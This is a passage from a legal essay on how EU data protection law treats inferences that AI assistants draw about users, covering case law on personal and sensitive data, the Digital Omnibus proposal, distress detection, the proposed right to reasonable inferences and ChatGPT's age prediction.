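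"She is probably pregnant" differs from the legal analysis in *YS* because it assesses a fact about her body, much as "obese" does in Sharpston's example, and applies no rule to her. The list of what she asked about is personal data on any reading. The statement about remedies concerns medicine and no one in particular, like the exam questions the Court excluded from personal data in *Nowak*. Only "I should suggest that she ask a midwife" closely resembles the analysis in *YS*, because it applies general guidance to her situation.

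The best answer is therefore that the inference is personal data wherever it appears in the reasoning, but that some of the steps around it may not be. *YS* allows an organisation to black out the other parts of a document before handing over a copy. In the invoice example the provider could black out little, since the whole of "these questions look like someone covering up false invoices" is an assessment of the user. No ruling of the Court of Justice deals with a language model's reasoning, and a provider could reasonably argue for a wider exception, but it would have to explain why a private company should benefit from the Court's concern about access to government files.

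A firm that builds a product on Claude may hold Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, so it knows who its customer is but cannot read the text. Deloitte was in the reverse position in *EDPS v SRB*, because it could read the comments it received but did not know who had written them. The judgment does not cover the firm's situation, so a customer who wants to see the reasoning would do better to ask whoever holds the decryption key.

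### Obtaining, correcting and deleting an inference

In *YS* the Court accepted a full and intelligible summary of the personal data in place of a copy of the document. Article 15 of the GDPR goes further and requires the controller to provide a copy of the data. In the CRIF case the Court interpreted this as a faithful reproduction, which may include extracts or whole documents if the person needs them to understand the data. A provider that gives users an incomplete summary of what its assistant has stored about them has not fully answered a request for access. However, the copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, and a provider may invoke its trade secrets.

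If a fully automated decision significantly affects the user, she is also entitled to an explanation. In 2025, the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. If an automated system closes a user's account, she might use this right to learn why, even if a court decided that the model's reasoning was not personal data.

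The right to correction is more limited. *Nowak* does not allow a candidate to improve his wrong answers after the exam by calling them inaccurate. Accuracy depends on why an organisation holds the data, and an exam is meant to find out what the candidate knew on the day, so his mistakes are accurate evidence of that. He could demand a correction if the institute had attached another candidate's answers to his name, lost some of his pages, or recorded comments that did not match what the examiner thought. The law does not require the examiner to change an assessment that was recorded correctly.

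This limit protects some inferences from correction more than others. The provider may keep a safety score to record how its system rated a conversation at a particular time, and that record can be accurate even if the rating was unreasonable. The purpose of a stored memory is to give the assistant current facts about the user. If she is not pregnant, "User is pregnant" fails that purpose, and she has a strong claim to have it corrected. If the model's conclusion was a probability of 0.85, an unqualified "User is pregnant" also misstates that assessment, and she may also have a claim under the Court's remark about comments that do not match the examiner's view.

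A provider that stored the 0.85 itself would be in a stronger position. Guidance endorsed by the board discusses a medical system that places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if he never develops the disease, because it recorded only that he was more likely to. The patient may still add a statement to the record, for instance that a better test gave a different result.

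A probability can still be wrong. If the user's sister asked the questions on a shared account, the 0.85 is about the sister, as with the swapped exam scripts. The system may also be badly calibrated. If only 60 of every hundred users who receive a score of 0.85 are pregnant, the score is too high for all of them, including the 60. No user could discover this from her own case, so the provider or a data protection authority with access to results for many users would have to check.

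A correct probability can also become incorrect when new information arrives. Suppose 100 users have a score of 0.85, and 85 of them are pregnant. The assistant asks each user whether she is pregnant, and 1 in 20 of the pregnant users and 19 in 20 of the others say no. That is about 4 pregnant users and 14 others, so a user who says no has a probability of about 0.23 of being pregnant (4.25 out of 18.5). These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures a denial is strong evidence that the user is not pregnant, and the provider's own method would no longer support keeping the 0.85 after she objected.

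Erasure may be the more useful right. The Court suggested in *Nowak* that a candidate could have his script and the comments destroyed once nobody could challenge the result, because they would no longer serve any purpose. A note from March that a user is pregnant will be out of date by the following January at the latest, and the provider will struggle to justify keeping it. But the assistant may draw the same conclusion again from any remaining chats, so a user who is not pregnant may be better protected if the provider keeps a record of her saying so.

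### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. One amendment would have added to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if someone else can. The Commission said this reflected the Court's case law, and it does resemble *EDPS v SRB*. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's data protection authorities opposed the change in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

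The Commission also proposed changes to Article 9, which protects special category data. A leaked draft would have limited this protection to data that directly reveal sensitive facts, such as a person's health, which would have excluded most inferences. The Commission dropped this limit from the published proposal and instead added exceptions, including one for sensitive data that remain in the material used to develop or run an AI system despite efforts to keep them out.

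In the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, a compromise text of February 20, 2026, removed the amended definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The campaign group EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). So did France and Poland, according to the governments' comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

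The argument resumed in the summer, when Germany and Sweden wanted to exclude information from the law if an organisation cannot identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change (Tar, 2026, *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus*). A compromise of September 3 left the general definition unchanged but provided that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*).

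The governments' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, which the Council circulated as document 14756/26. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The text leaves the general definition of personal data in place and adds a separate article on pseudonymisation. Readers disagree about how much that article changes in practice. White writes that the Council kept the existing definition. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, calls the definition "relative", and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that it is unchanged only on the surface.

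None of these versions would much change the status of an assistant's inferences held by the provider, because the dispute is over who can identify a person, and a provider can usually identify its account holders. The Council's text leaves "relating to" unchanged, so the *Nowak* test would still apply. The contractor who checks coded memories would have a clearer basis for saying that the GDPR does not apply to it. The rules on training may affect users more. The Council's position would let companies train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, subject to a right to object. The campaign group noyb attacked this as "digital expropriation" in its *AI* (2026).

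The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. The draft largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the political camps were still far apart in early October, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does, and the current definition remains in force in the meantime.

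## Inferred health, sexuality and politics under EU law

A provider can usually find a lawful ground, such as a contract with the user, for holding an inference that counts as personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR makes this much harder if the inference reveals the user's health, sexual orientation or political opinions. The question of whether a guess "reveals" anything became urgent in 2019, when Austrians learned that their postal company had been estimating which parties they favoured.

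### The Austrian Post affair

Österreichische Post delivers letters and sells addresses to advertisers. From 2017 it hired polling firms to ask anonymous respondents whether they were interested in election advertising, and to record their age, education, income and place of residence. It then divided the population into marketing groups by these characteristics. For each group, it combined the polls with regional election results to calculate how likely a member was to want advertising from each of five parties. Finally, it assigned each named person to a group and gave that person the group's scores.

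In VwGH (2021), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, or VwGH) describes the data that the Austrian Post sold. Buyers received each person's name, address and date of birth, with a rating of "very low", "low", "high" or "very high" for each political party. Suppose 40 percent of the women in one group want advertising from the Greens, and the Post rates this "high". Every woman in the group receives that rating, including the 60 percent who don't want the advertising.

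The Post asked nobody for consent. After press reports, the Austrian data protection authority (DSB) opened an inquiry on January 8, 2019, and five weeks later ordered the Post to stop. It also imposed an €18 million fine, which the Post contested. According to datenrecht.ch, the profiles covered about 2.2 million people. So many of them complained that the DSB's cases before the Federal Administrative Court rose from 164 to 319, an increase that the DSB's *Newsletter 2/2021* (2021) attributes mainly to the Post.

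The Post argued that its scores described groups and were at most a presumption about any individual. It added that if the scores were personal data, nobody could publish election results, because readers can use those to guess how a neighbour votes. The VwGH replied that the Post had attached each score to a named person, which an election analysis does not do. A statement of probability about an identified person is information about that person, whether or not it is correct. The Post also relied on *YS*, but the court saw no similarity between a legal analysis and a calculated estimate of someone's political leanings. It thought this so clear that it did not refer the question to the Court of Justice.

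It was harder to decide whether the scores came under Article 9. The Post argued that they did not, because a political opinion can emerge only from something the person has said or done. The VwGH disagreed, adopting the reasoning of Austria's Supreme Court for civil cases (Oberster Gerichtshof, or OGH), which had ruled in April 2021 for a man whom the Post had placed in the target group for the far-right Freedom Party. The OGH relied on the purpose of Article 9, which is partly to protect people from discrimination. An employer who rejects a man because a database links him to the Freedom Party harms him just as much whether or not he votes for it.

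The OGH accepted, however, that data do not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them. The case did not concern the addresses and other details the Post had started from. The VwGH added that indirect indications are enough if an average, objective outsider could recognise the opinion. Even a low score for every party conveys a political attitude. An assistant's conclusion that a user supports a certain party is easier to classify as sensitive than the Post's scores, because it usually comes from what the user wrote rather than from how the neighbours vote.

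In a second judgment on the same day, VwGH (2021), the court annulled the authority's formal declaration that the Post had broken the law, because Austrian law did not let the authority make such a declaration in an inquiry it had opened itself. The order to stop remained in force.

### What a wrong guess is worth

The man in the Freedom Party's target group also wanted €1,000 in compensation. He said that learning of the score had greatly upset him, made him lose confidence and left him feeling exposed, although the Post had not passed it to anyone. RPC's *CJEU rules on right to compensation under Article 82 EU GDPR* reports that the Austrian courts granted him an injunction but refused compensation at first instance and on appeal. The OGH then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

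In *UI v Österreichische Post*, the Court held that a claimant seeking compensation must prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them (CJEU, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right*, press release, 2023). The damage need not meet any threshold of seriousness. National law determines the amount of compensation, which must be full and effective.

A user who discovers a false note that she is pregnant therefore cannot claim money unless she shows that the note harmed her, for instance by causing real distress. In another case against the Post, a regional court in Feldkirch awarded €800 at first instance. Sums this small rarely justify the cost of a lawsuit, so a regulator's order to stop is likely to matter more to a provider than one user's claim.

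### From a partner's name to a packet of medicine

The Austrian courts ruled on scores that a company had deliberately calculated, but the Court of Justice has since applied Article 9 to data that could reveal a sensitive trait even if nobody had inferred it. *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call *OT*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but anyone who reads that a man's partner is called Tomas can infer his probable sexual orientation.

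The Court held that publishing data that indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation is processing of special category data, even if a reader needs "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" to work it out. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and the Court accepted that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. It still declined to treat the categories differently, because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and reading "concerning" narrowly would weaken the protection.

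A partner's name is strong evidence, but *OT* left open what happens if the deduction is mistaken, a question *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) settled. Germany's competition authority had objected that Meta collected data on Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. A visit to a clinic's website, for example, might reveal something about the visitor's health. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if the data can reveal sensitive information, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. A national court must still check that the data can reveal such information. The ruling in effect answered a question from another dispute with Meta, the OGH's *6 Ob 56/21k*, about data that let a company filter users by politics or sexual orientation for advertising.

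The note "User is pregnant" is therefore health data even if the user is not pregnant. The Court also held that the information may concern someone other than the user, so a note that the user's sister is pregnant is health data about the sister.

The evidence was weaker still in the CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), better known as *Lindenapotheke* after the pharmacy. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, where customers entered their name, a delivery address and details of the product. A rival pharmacist sued because customers had no opportunity to consent to the processing of health data.

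Advocate General Maciej Szpunar favoured a narrower test, under which courts would ask whether the circumstances allowed a conclusion about the customer's health with some certainty. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* explains that people often buy such medicines to keep at home or to give to someone else. The Court disagreed with Szpunar and held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were for the customers "only with a certain degree of probability, and not with absolute certainty". It also refused to distinguish between types of medicine, so an order for ordinary painkillers counts, although it reveals little about the buyer.

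The Court held that the orders were health data because someone could draw a conclusion about the customers' health from them, and it did not ask whether the pharmacist had done so. In the pregnancy example, the questions about folic acid and nausea are therefore probably health data before the assistant infers anything, and the 0.85 only adds another item of health data. A provider cannot avoid Article 9 by training its assistant not to draw the conclusion.

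None of these judgments gives a minimum probability. The medicines had a medical purpose, which ties an order closely to somebody's health. A single question about how much notice an employer needs for parental leave could come from a father, a manager or a law student, so a court might treat any conclusion about pregnancy as too vague. The inference is stronger if the same person has already asked three questions about folic acid. The legal status of a message therefore depends on what the provider already holds about the person who wrote it.

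In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court applied Article 9 to a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. It held that the operator of an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The operator must also check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent.

### Which exception could cover a pregnancy

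A provider that processes sensitive data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9. The OGH (2025) repeated this rule in November 2025 in a user's case against Meta. Article 6 allows processing that is necessary for a contract with the user, but Article 9 contains no such exception, so the user's request for advice and the provider's agreement to give it are not enough.

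Explicit consent is the most promising exception. The CJEU requires the company to state the purposes of the processing accurately, completely and in easily understood terms. In *Meta*, it added that users must be free to refuse particular operations that are not necessary for the service and still use the service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee for a version without those operations. The company must prove that the user consented.

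A switch labelled "memory", with a sentence about remembering useful details, would probably fail this test for an inferred pregnancy. The assistant could instead ask "Shall I remember that you are pregnant?", but it would already have drawn the inference, and the question could reveal the pregnancy to anyone who shares the user's screen. A better design would ask before the first health question, with separate requests for using health information to answer, storing conclusions about health, and using health information for advertising. A user who accepted only the first would still get advice on nausea, but the assistant would not save a note about her health.

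A user's consent covers only her own data. If she asks about her sister's pregnancy and names her, the sister has not consented. In *Lindenapotheke* the Court noted that a medicine order may also reveal health information about someone other than the customer, who may mention a family member in the order or have the medicine delivered to another person's home. A provider could reduce the problem by not storing health information about third parties, but it would still process that information to answer the question.

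The other exceptions are less useful here. One covers data that a person has manifestly made public. The Court limits this to data the person deliberately made accessible to an unlimited audience, so a private chat does not qualify. Another covers healthcare under a contract with a health professional. A midwife's practice that offers its patients an assistant might rely on it, but a general AI provider could not.

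The Post also relied on two other exceptions. The first, for substantial public interest, requires a basis in EU or national law, and the Post cited an Austrian statute on address dealers. The Federal Administrative Court rejected this argument, and the Post did not pursue it further. The second, for legal claims, let the Post keep some scores for use in expected litigation. A provider could likewise keep a disputed note about a pregnancy until the dispute ended, but the exception would not justify writing the note.

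### Whether every conversation becomes sensitive

If an uncertain, unintended and possibly wrong deduction is enough for Article 9 to apply, the article covers much of ordinary conversation. A request for recipes without pork may indicate a religion, and a question about pollen may indicate an allergy. Dash and colleagues found health notes in the memories of about a third of the ChatGPT users they studied, and even more users must have typed something from which a reader could deduce a health condition.

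The *Meta* judgment makes this more serious for assistants. If a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. If a provider stores months of chats as a single history, one question about nausea may bring the entire history under the prohibition.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton that more than 85 companies help to fund, made this objection in June 2026. Its paper *Simplification that Delivers* argues that the courts have turned a targeted safeguard into an "indiscriminate barrier", and that they treat a company that exploits people's weaknesses the same as one that uses sensitive data to find bias in its own system. CIPL wants Article 9 to depend on how a company uses the data, what it intends and how much harm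 it risks. If legislators will not go that far, CIPL asks for exceptions for incidental processing and for uses that promote safety.

As the courts have already recognized, harm to a person does not depend on what the company intended when it collected the data. A provider may record "User is pregnant" only to improve its recipe suggestions, but the note is just as damaging if her employer later sees it. In November 2025, noyb made a related objection to the leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus. The draft would have protected people who disclose a health condition or sexual orientation, but not people whose condition or orientation a company had only inferred, even though they may have more reason to keep it private.

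As a compromise, the European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on targeting exempt a platform from Article 9 if it draws no sensitive inferences and takes steps to prevent them. This would give a provider a reason to stop its assistant from recording conclusions about a user's health. But the guidelines predate all three of the Court's judgments and are hard to reconcile with *Lindenapotheke*, in which the possibility of deducing health information was enough for Article 9 to apply.

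CIPL is right that the rule is too broad to follow to the letter. No provider can obtain explicit consent from everyone whose name and illness a user might mention. But CIPL's proposed test also has a weakness, because it depends on a company's intentions, which the company itself knows best. The Post's official record of its processing stated that it handled no sensitive data, and it described the scores as a way to reduce wasted advertising. CIPL's test would probably still have caught the Post, which sold the scores to political parties, but only after someone had discovered the sales.

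### Detecting distress

CIPL's request for a safety exception matters most for systems that look for users in danger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. It cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly alter the figures.

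Totals across users are not personal data, but a system that acts on individual users has to attach a conclusion to each account it flags. The GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health, so Article 9 covers a record that a user may be suicidal and the messages that led to it.

Most such records could be wrong. If 150 of 100,000 users are planning suicide, a hypothetical detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Only about 12 percent of the flagged users would be in danger. After *Meta*, the mistaken records are health data too, so a novelist whose draft triggers the detector has the same protection as a person in crisis.

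The exception that seems to fit this situation best covers processing necessary to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. It covers an unconscious patient. An adult who describes a plan to end her life can still respond to a request for consent, so the provider would have to argue that the crisis had left her unable to decide. This may be true of some users in psychosis, but it cannot be true of the hundreds of millions whose conversations the system must check to find them.

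Meta tried a similar argument under Article 6, where the rule on vital interests does not require incapacity. The CJEU held that a commercial social network could not invoke the protection of its users' lives "in a purely abstract and preventive manner" to justify processing their data. Meta was defending its collection of data from other websites, and the danger is far more concrete when an assistant is reading a user's own description of an overdose. The reasoning still suggests that acting on a conversation that has already revealed an emergency is much easier to defend than scanning every conversation in advance.

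Notices to other people raise a further difficulty because they disclose the inference. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced controls that let a parent link an account to a teenager's. If its systems detect signs of acute distress, people review the case and may alert the parent. The teenager has to accept the link, but may not be consenting freely if the parents insist on it. Each member state sets the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to online services themselves, so a parent cannot simply consent on behalf of a 17-year-old. A false alert could also reveal other private information. For example, a girl who asks how many anti-nausea tablets she can safely take may not want her parents to read the conversation that explains why she needs them.

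OpenAI has also announced work on trusted contacts, whom adult users could name in advance for the company to alert. This fits Article 9 better because the user chooses while she is well, knows who will receive the alert, and can withdraw her consent later. However, it protects only people who sign up, and those at greatest risk may have nobody to name.

ChatGPT's safety summaries are harder to base on consent, because turning memory off does not stop them. If European users cannot refuse the processing, the provider cannot rely on their consent and would need another exception.

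A duty to protect users could provide an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR, but only if a legislature writes it. The exception for substantial public interest requires an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but a Californian statute cannot satisfy Article 9. A general duty of care in a European country's negligence law probably cannot either, because it does not specify who may see the inference or how long the provider may keep it. A provider could then be fined for looking for warning signs even though it could be sued for missing them.

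EU law already takes two approaches to this kind of conflict. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors but does not require them to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. *Russmedia*, by contrast, requires a marketplace to identify sensitive advertisements, which it cannot do without examining what each one reveals about a person. A law on distress could combine the two by requiring an assistant to respond to danger apparent in the current conversation, without requiring the provider to store a score or search old chats. The assistant would still have to infer that the user was in danger, but it could offer her a crisis line without recording that it thought she was suicidal.

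## The proposal for a right to reasonable inferences

If an AI assistant records "User is pregnant", EU law entitles the user to a copy of that note, and she can often require the provider to correct or erase it. But the law does not generally require the provider to justify such inferences before making them. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposed that the law should require this.

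### Control over data but not over conclusions

Wachter and Mittelstadt object that data protection law mostly governs the data that go into an analysis, and regulates much less what a company may conclude from them. A company needs a lawful ground for processing a person's data, must say what the data are for, and must correct mistakes in them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data, because the rights to see, correct, delete and object are all weaker for an inference than for a fact the person supplied. A company can often cite trade secrets in response to a request about an inference, which it could hardly do for a date of birth. They therefore don't think the most important question is whether an inference is personal data.

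Wachter and Mittelstadt trace the problem to the Court of Justice. In *YS* and *Nowak*, the Court left people who disagree with an assessment to seek a remedy in the law of the field concerned, such as immigration law or the rules of an exam. This works tolerably well against public authorities, which usually have to follow legal standards when they decide. Private companies must obey anti-discrimination law, but otherwise, as they point out in a summary of their paper, few binding rules tell companies how to judge people. A right to contest a company's judgement is therefore of little use, because the challenger has to show that the company broke a standard, and there may not be one.

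A company can also build a profile from anonymous data, or from other people's data, and only later apply it to someone new. Once the company applies the profile to her, she has rights over the result, but not over the data used to build it. Similarly, the pregnant user cannot ask to inspect the strangers' writing from which a language model learned to recognise her situation. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the company to justify its conclusion about her, whatever data it used, without giving her rights over strangers' data.

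### What a company would have to justify

The right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which the paper defines by two conditions. The first is that the inference invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. The second is that it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it to make an important decision. The paper joins the conditions with "and" in one place and "or" in others. It recommends "or" as a starting point, because requiring both might exclude too many inferences.

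The choice between "or" and "and" changes which of an assistant's inferences qualify. With "or", the note "User is pregnant" qualifies because it concerns her health, and the 0.9 in the invoice example qualifies because it could ruin the man's reputation, but "User likes short answers" does not. With "and", the pregnancy note would probably not qualify, since a test can verify it.

Before using high-risk inferences at scale, a company would have to explain three things:

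1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The first explanation concerns values as well as facts. The speed at which people click might predict who will default on a loan and still be an unacceptable reason to refuse one. The expected benefit must be proportionate to the damage to privacy, and Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want the company alone to judge whether it is. At a minimum, the company would disclose what it intends to infer, how far it relies on stand-ins for sensitive traits, and any link between data and conclusion that people would not expect. The words "at scale" let companies experiment first, which they need to do to find out whether a method works.

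Suppose a provider wants its assistant to record when it infers that a user is pregnant, so that it can give safer advice about food and medicine. Questions about folic acid and nausea seem an acceptable basis for the inference, because the user asked them to get health advice. The inference is relevant because pregnancy changes the advice. To establish reliability, the provider would have to show that its probabilities are well calibrated. If the provider wanted to use the inference to sell advertising for prams instead, the data and the error rate would be the same, but the purpose would be much harder to defend.

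Germany had already tried a similar rule for credit scoring. From 2010, its data protection law required companies that calculated credit scores to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data. They could not base a prediction on an address alone, and they had to tell people if they used addresses at all. These provisions had lapsed by the time Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, though a 2017 law keeps most of the conditions.

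The second half of the right applies after the company has drawn the inference. A person could object that the inference is wrong, or that it rests on invasive or unreliable data, and could supply further information. In Wachter and Mittelstadt's examples, a company infers that Jessie owns her home and that Jade will default on a loan within five years. Jessie can prove that she rents, and Wachter and Mittelstadt assume the company will correct its records because accurate data benefit both sides. Jade cannot disprove a prediction about the next five years, but she could argue that the company ignored her new job.

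The company could hear Jade out and change nothing. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* says explicitly that it does not aim to transfer decisions from companies to individuals, and it describes contesting an inference as a dialogue. This makes the proposal easier for businesses to accept, but the protection it gives then depends mostly on the justification provided beforehand and on whoever checks it.

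### Whether existing law already does this

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the GDPR does not already contain these duties. Article 5 requires companies to process personal data fairly, accurately and for specified purposes, and to use no more than they need. They argue that companies choose their own purposes and describe them vaguely, and that the rules on accuracy and necessity seem to apply only to the data a company starts from. They read "fairly" as mainly a duty to inform people. The European Data Protection Board has linked fairness to what people reasonably expect, but Wachter and Mittelstadt answer that a practice can become normal and still be unjustifiable.

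The paper's reply was stronger in 2019 than it is now. The Court has since applied Article 9 to guesses about health and politics even when they are wrong, which gives sensitive inferences much more legal protection than the paper described. The Court has also brought some inferences under Article 22, which restricts automated decisions.

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors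 and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was too low. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

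Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on her explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if nobody complains. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights, and must also require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors. EU law already requires much of Wachter and Mittelstadt's third justification for scores of this kind.

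The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score would not be a decision if lenders gave it little weight. In the invoice example, suppose the provider's staff review every conversation that scores 0.9 and decide whether to close the account. The Court's reasoning suggests that the score is the real decision if they close 99 of every 100 accounts, but probably not if they close only 30.

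*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the customer refused a mobile phone contract costing only €10 a month, dealt with what a company must explain. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit, the company gave her information that made her credit look very good. The Court required an explanation of the method actually applied. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not an intelligible explanation. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be more useful.

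A company can meet this duty and still use a bad method. It could explain that it marked the customer down for clicking too fast, and that slower clicking would have raised her score. But the right to an explanation would not require the company to show that clicking speed has anything to do with paying bills. Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that explanations achieve little without a standard for judging what they reveal.

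Both judgments also apply only to decisions with significant effects, and most conversations with an assistant involve no such decision. If ChatGPT leaves unpasteurised cheese out of a recipe because of a note that the user is pregnant, it has acted on an inference about her health, but a court is unlikely to find the effect as significant as that of a refused loan. She can request the note under the ordinary right of access, but she has no right to human review under Article 22, and the duty to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet* does not apply. This remains true even if the assistant adjusts hundreds of replies over a year, although together the adjustments may affect her more than one rejected phone contract would.

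Wachter and Mittelstadt's first condition would fill this gap, because an inference that invades privacy counts as high-risk even if no decision follows. Covering such inferences is much of what the proposal would still add to EU law.

### Secrets, vagueness and correct guesses

Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that companies have legitimate interests in their models and reject letting individuals veto or control them. Under their proposal, a company could justify its method to a regulator instead of publishing it. The Court adopted much the same solution in *Dun & Bradstreet*. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A member state may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austrian law had done. The trade secrets objection is therefore much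 weaker than it was in 2019.

Free expression is a harder problem, and "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" does little more than note that the right must be balanced against it. An assistant that tells a user "these symptoms could mean you are pregnant" is giving her information she may badly want. A provider that had to justify every such conclusion in advance might train its assistant to say less. The proposal targets types of inference used at large scale, so the provider would not need clearance for each sentence. But an assistant can make so many types of inference that no provider could list them all. The right suits systems built to reach one particular conclusion, such as a safety score or an age estimate, much better than it suits open conversation.

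Companies might also object that "reasonable" is too vague to comply with. The three justifications narrow the word down, and the German rule on credit scores shows that a legislature can write parts of them into law. Reliability is the easiest part to make precise. Wachter and Mittelstadt want minimum standards for testing inference methods before and after deployment, but they propose no figures and leave open whether thresholds should differ between sectors. Whether a type of data is an acceptable basis for a conclusion is partly a political question, so better statistics will not settle it. Regulators should probably decide case by case and publish their reasons, though early cases would then be hard to predict.

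A correct inference can do as much harm as a mistaken one. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite the American retailer Target, which predicted customers' pregnancies, as an example of invasive inference. A customer who wants to keep her pregnancy private is worse off if the prediction is right. Under the proposal's first two justifications, even a perfect prediction can fail because the data or the purpose is unacceptable. Contesting the prediction would help her less, because she could object that it is invasive but would have no correction to offer, and the company could keep it.

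Finally, checking inferences requires personal data. To find out whether 0.85 is a fair estimate, the provider has to learn which of its users are pregnant, and asking them all would be more intrusive than the original guess. It could instead test the method on volunteers and delete their answers afterwards. The problem is harder to avoid when a person challenges an inference about herself, since under the proposal she would be expected to supply more information about herself.

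### ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age

OpenAI's age prediction is a good test of the proposal because the company built it to infer one thing, whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced its introduction on consumer plans on January 20, with the EU to follow within weeks. Since August 18, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone the system estimates to be under 18 in a version with extra restrictions, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks. At the end of October, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI said it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking new signals and can move a user at any time.

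The estimate might not count as high-risk. Age is easy to verify and rarely embarrassing, and an adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager keeps her account. She loses sexual, romantic and violent role play and some graphic content. Under a change announced in October, she would also lose practical information about weapons and security systems, so a crime novelist could no longer ask how a burglar gets past an alarm. These losses are real, but a court might well find them too small for Article 22, in which case the *SCHUFA* safeguards would not apply. The stakes are higher for a 13-year-old misclassified as an adult, since she misses protections meant for her, and a regulator might reasonably treat the estimate as high-risk for that reason.

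In January, OpenAI's list of the signals it uses to predict a user's age included the age of the account but not the topics the user talks about. The late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* includes those topics. Hours of use seem a fairly harmless basis for the prediction. Topics are more intrusive, because the system has to draw on the content of conversations to identify them. They can also mislead, since a maths teacher and her pupils may ask about the same equations. OpenAI does not publish how much each signal counts or whether any stands in for a sensitive trait, so it provides only part of the disclosure that Wachter and Mittelstadt want.

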